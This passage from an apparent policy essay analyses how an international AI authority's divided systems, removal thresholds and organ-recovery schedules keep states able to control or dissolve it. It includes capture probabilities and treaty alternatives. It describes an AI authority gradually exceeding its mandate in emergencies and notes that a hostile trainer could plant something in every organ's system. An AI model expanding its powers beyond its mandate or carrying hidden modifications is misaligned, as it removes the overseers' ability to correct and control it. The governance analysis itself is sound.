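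The states could choose a separate ranking for each kind of act, according to which mistake would be harder to repair, because no single ranking suits every order. An order to stop should prevail over an order to retrain a system or copy its weights, because the authority can do those things later. A court order should prevail over sanctions and the sealing of buildings, but the hearing should have a short deadline so that an owner gains little by asking for one. If the authority is already containing a dangerous system, containment should continue until two organs agree to end it.

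The auditors would still have good reason to worry about the secretariat's system. The authority could keep a second containment system ready under another organ's control, and let the auditors switch off the secretariat's system only once the second had taken over. It would have to pay for a system that might sit idle for years, and test the handover regularly, since a fault would otherwise show up only during an emergency.

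## Whether the division lets states remove the authority

States can live with an authority that deadlocks or sometimes rules against them, as long as they can still remove it. Whether dividing its systems protects that ability for decades depends on the rule for removal and on how quickly states can regain control of an organ.

### If the treaty has no rule

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), states can end a treaty as its text provides or with the consent of every party. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the UN Charter has no termination clause. If an AI authority's founding treaty also lacked one, a single state friendly to the authority could keep it in existence by refusing consent.

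Most treaties deal only with one state leaving. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. Leaving is a poor substitute for removal, since the authority carries on with fewer members and the state that left has lost its vote. Other states may also dispute the exit, as the UN does with North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke suggests four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. A state leaving because a rival had captured the authority would remain under the authority's orders for those months.

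### How many organs removal should take

Suppose an act needs the consent of *k* of the *n* organs, and removing the authority needs *r* of them. Somebody who has captured *k* organs can act without anyone else's consent. Just before that point they hold *k* − 1 organs, and *n* − *k* + 1 are still free. The free organs can remove the authority at every stage up to then only if

*r* ≤ *n* − *k* + 1.

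With four organs and three consents needed for an act, removal can require at most two organs (*r* ≤ 2). If removal required three, a bloc that held two organs could not give orders, but the other two could not remove it, and it could wait to gain a third.

As with split keys, *n* − *k* + 1 organs are also enough to block an act, so under the rule any group that can block the authority can remove it. An expiry date would have the same effect without a separate vote. If the authority's mandate lapsed unless three of the four organs renewed it, any two could end it by doing nothing. If the signed permissions that its AI systems need to run expired on the same day, the systems would stop too.

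Finke favors fixed terms for agreements that limit AI, because everyone can tell when they end and states have used them before. But companies that expect an agreement to lapse can prepare to race ahead, and lobbyists can time their campaigns to the renewal date. An authority renewed yearly would face that pressure every year, while one with a ten-year mandate could be controlled by the wrong people for most of a decade.

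The organs should also be able to use the power without winning a technical argument. Rost thinks overriding an AI authority must not require more ability than the overriding body has. Judges might never be able to prove that somebody had secretly retrained the council's system, but they can refuse to sign a renewal. But an authority that can be removed without proof is easy to threaten, a danger that worried the tribunal in the Bustani case.

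### Dissolving the authority to protect a friend

A low threshold for removal can help a state that has broken the rules. Suppose Northland's allies control the council and the assembly, and inspectors are about to open its warehouse. If removal takes two organs (*r* = 2), the council and the assembly could dissolve the authority before the inspection. If it takes three (*r* = 3), they could not, but the courts and the secretariat also could not remove the authority if Northland's bloc controlled the other two organs.

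With four organs, no threshold works if two are in hostile hands. Suppose *r* of the *n* organs must agree to dissolve the authority, and *c* organs are hostile. Then *r* must be greater than *c*, so that the hostile organs cannot dissolve the authority by themselves, and no greater than *n* − *c*, so that the others can. Both conditions can be met only if *n* is at least 2*c* + 1. Three or four organs can therefore withstand one hostile organ, but it takes five to withstand two.

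That is a good argument for a fifth body, perhaps a panel of judges from national supreme courts. Acts and removal would then each need three consents out of five, which fits the rule. Requiring three consents out of five would let through 5.8% of unwarranted acts, compared with 2.7% for three out of four, assuming the error rates behind the earlier approval table and independent mistakes. The panel would also need its own AI system, with its own keys and engineers. Otherwise it would depend on one of the organs it was supposed to judge.

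It would be easier to make dissolution less useful to Northland. Two organs could have the power to suspend the authority. Suspension would stop new sanctions and any retraining of the authority's systems, but existing seals and inspections would stay in force. Ending the authority permanently would require a vote by the governments themselves. The limits on AI chips could also continue to bind states after the authority ended, so that dissolving it would not make the warehouse legal.

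The treaty would also have to say what happens if the governments never hold that vote. If the suspension lapses after 90 days, a bloc that has captured two organs can get the authority running again just by delaying the vote, whereas if the authority ends after 90 days, Northland's friends can use the same delay to abolish it. Ending the authority seems the better default if the states fear a captured authority more than a period without one, but states that expect an AI catastrophe within a few years might reasonably choose to let the suspension lapse.

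### Thirty years of small risks

States lose the power to remove the authority once somebody has captured three of the four organs. Nobody has measured how often organs like these are captured. To illustrate how likely such a loss is, suppose each organ has a 2% chance of being captured every year, independently of the others, and that once captured, it stays captured.

If each organ has a 2% chance of capture each year, its chance of being captured within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The chance that at least three of the four are captured in that time is 4 × 0.45³ × 0.55 + 0.45⁴, or about 25% using unrounded figures. Division nearly halves the risk of relying on a single office, but 25% is still high for an institution meant to be permanent.

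Now suppose the states can recover a captured organ by replacing its leaders and engineers and reinstalling its AI system, and that this takes four years on average. The states then usually recover an organ before two more are captured, and the chance that somebody holds three at once at any time in the 30 years falls to about 3%.

| Arrangement (2% yearly risk per organ) | Chance of losing control within 30 years |
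|---|---|
| One office | 45% |
| Four organs, three needed to act, no recovery | 25% |
| Eight organs, six needed to act, no recovery | 9% |
| Four organs, recovery after ten years on average | 8% |
| Four organs, recovery after four years on average | 3% |

The power to recover an organ matters more than the number of organs. Doubling the number helps about as much as recovering an organ slowly and much less than recovering one quickly, and it adds four more bodies that can delay a decision.

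The risk is 3% if a captured organ can always be recovered, whoever holds the others. If recovery needs the consent of all three other organs, it stops working once two are captured, and the risk rises to about 12%. Letting any two organs recover a third is worse, because two captured organs could use that power to take over one that was still free. If recovery takes four years, the chance that two organs are captured at the same time at some point in the 30 years is about 29%.

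A recovery process that no organ has to approve would be safer. The treaty could require that each organ's leaders and key-holding engineers be replaced every eight years, and that its AI system be reinstalled from a version several states had tested. A capture that began at a random moment would then last four years on average. The organs should take turns, one every two years, so that a bloc with a temporary majority could not fill all of them at once.

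The weakest assumption here is that the organs would be captured independently. A bloc that wins every election, or a company that trains all four systems, could take control of several organs in a single year. Even if the chance of this were only 0.5% a year, it would be 14% over 30 years, far more than the 3% that remains after good recovery. Scheduled resets could even help a hostile trainer by giving it a regular chance to install something in every organ.

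Even without capture, states could lose the power to remove the authority. Rost describes how an AI authority that does its job well could outgrow its limits. Legislatures that admire its work give it more tasks. In an emergency it exceeds its mandate, and governments approve this afterwards because it helped. The boundaries between subjects are vague anyway. Rost compares this with the Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed for at most six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him for refusing. Modern emergency powers have tended to last longer and spread further.

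After thirty years under this division, the four organs could all be honest and have the legal right to dissolve the authority, yet not dare to because no government still employs people who can do the authority's work. The removal clause will stay usable only if states practise doing that work. For one week a year, they could run the inspections themselves with the authority's systems switched off, and find out what they had forgotten how to do.

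### Why states might dismantle the checks themselves

The division could also end by consent. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik ask why voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that freed their presidents from checks. Their answer is the effect mentioned earlier, that officeholders are cheap to bribe when checks leave them with little.

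In their model, a poor majority elects a president who can tax incomes and pass the money on to the poor, but who also wants some of it for himself. Without checks, he keeps as much as he wants and hands out the rest. The rich cannot profitably bribe him, because he already has what he wants and a large enough bribe would cost them more than they would save. With checks, the legislature stops him from keeping anything, so a bribe is worth a great deal to him. If the rich are organised well enough to offer one, they can pay him to stop helping the poor.

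Suppose there is 100 to hand out and an unchecked president would keep 20, leaving 80 for the poor. With checks, the poor get 100 if nobody bribes the president. If somebody does, they get nothing in the version where he cares mostly about money. If the chance of a bribe is 30%, the poor can expect 70 with checks, so they are better off voting to remove the checks. The same is true for any chance above 20%.

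Honest courts change the result. If incorruptible judges prevent half of the bribes, the chance of a successful bribe falls from 30% to 15%. The poor then expect 85 with checks, so they will keep the checks.

The history fits the model reasonably well. Several presidents of Ecuador had won office by promising redistribution and then dropped it. Rafael Correa, elected in 2006, told his supporters, "We won the elections, but not power", which he said belonged to banks, parties and the media. In 2008, 64% of voters approved a constitution that let him dissolve the legislature. But Acemoglu and colleagues concede that their cases do not establish the mechanism, and that the presidents never argued in public that checks make a leader cheaper to bribe.

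In the authority's case, the states would be the voters, and the rich minority would be a great power or a large AI company, which could bribe well-checked officials cheaply. The removal rule makes this worse, because with *r* = 2 a state that wants to remove the authority needs to bribe only two organs. Smaller states that suspected this might prefer one strong director-general with one AI system, because nobody could afford to bribe the director-general.

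The argument depends on whether the strong leader cares about the people who empowered him. In the model, the president comes from the poor majority and wants it to prosper. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if politicians cared only about their own gains, the poor would never want to remove checks. A director-general has no such tie to the smaller states, unless they choose one of their own and guess right about that person's loyalties. The model's president also stops taking money at some point, because each additional gain is worth less to him. Influence over the world's strongest AI systems may have no such limit. The model also has only one round, so voters never have to worry about getting the checks back, whereas small states that merged the four systems into one might not get another vote.

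States could still make the mistake of merging the organs' systems under one office, legally and for understandable reasons. The treaty should make merging the systems harder than dissolving the authority, so that states fed up with corrupt organs would find it easier to start again. The court example also suggests protecting the judges and their system first, since states that trust the courts to catch bribery have less reason to give up the other checks.

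### Three other answers

*One system bound by a charter.* The authority could have a single AI system that obeys its officials except when an order breaks a fixed text. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes something like this for states' own AI agents, which would follow instructions loyally but refuse to breach a designated treaty. The agent would work through and decide the legal question before acting. Unlike division, this could stop an unlawful act that all four organs support. It would also avoid contradictory orders from different organs' systems. But the safeguard would depend on one system's reading of the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) lists as a technical gap the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and decide it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define a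 model's intended behaviour, but notes that training sometimes fails to produce that behaviour. Retraining could also remove the charter. A charter would work better in each organ's system than in a single system replacing all four, and it could require the systems to stop working once the states have removed the authority.

The states could instead command a single system jointly, under rules like those Aarne and Petrie describe for AI chips, which change only when the major states have signed. No council or secretariat would then stand between the states and the system, so a bloc would have no organ to capture, and the states could remove the authority by letting their signatures expire. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", which would allow rules only to become more permissive. Applied to the authority, this would mean that its system's powers could shrink easily but grow only if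 everyone agreed, which would do more than four organs to limit the gradual expansion Rost describes. But if every signatory has a veto, the one least worried about AI decides how strict the rules are. Smaller states might have to share a single signature, and any mistake in the one system would affect everybody. If a large majority of votes were enough instead, Aarne and Petrie warn, the others could gang up on a major state, for example with rules that slow down the type of chip it relies on.

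*National AI outside the authority.* States could keep capable AI systems of their own, as the United States and China would under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This is the only one of the three that still works if somebody has captured the whole authority, because states would have the means to notice and resist outside it. Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two powers gives some idea of when this deters cheating. They value a lasting agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only for a side with more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. A rival with unrestricted computers of its own can respond as soon as it detects the breach, which keeps the cheater's chances closer to even. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. Every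 national system kept in reserve also makes a race easier to start. The protection is very unequal too. Finke puts China, the closest competitor, about seven months behind the United States, and most countries have no frontier developer at all. They would have to trust a great power's account of what the authority was doing, or pool their money for a shared system and then agree on who commands it.
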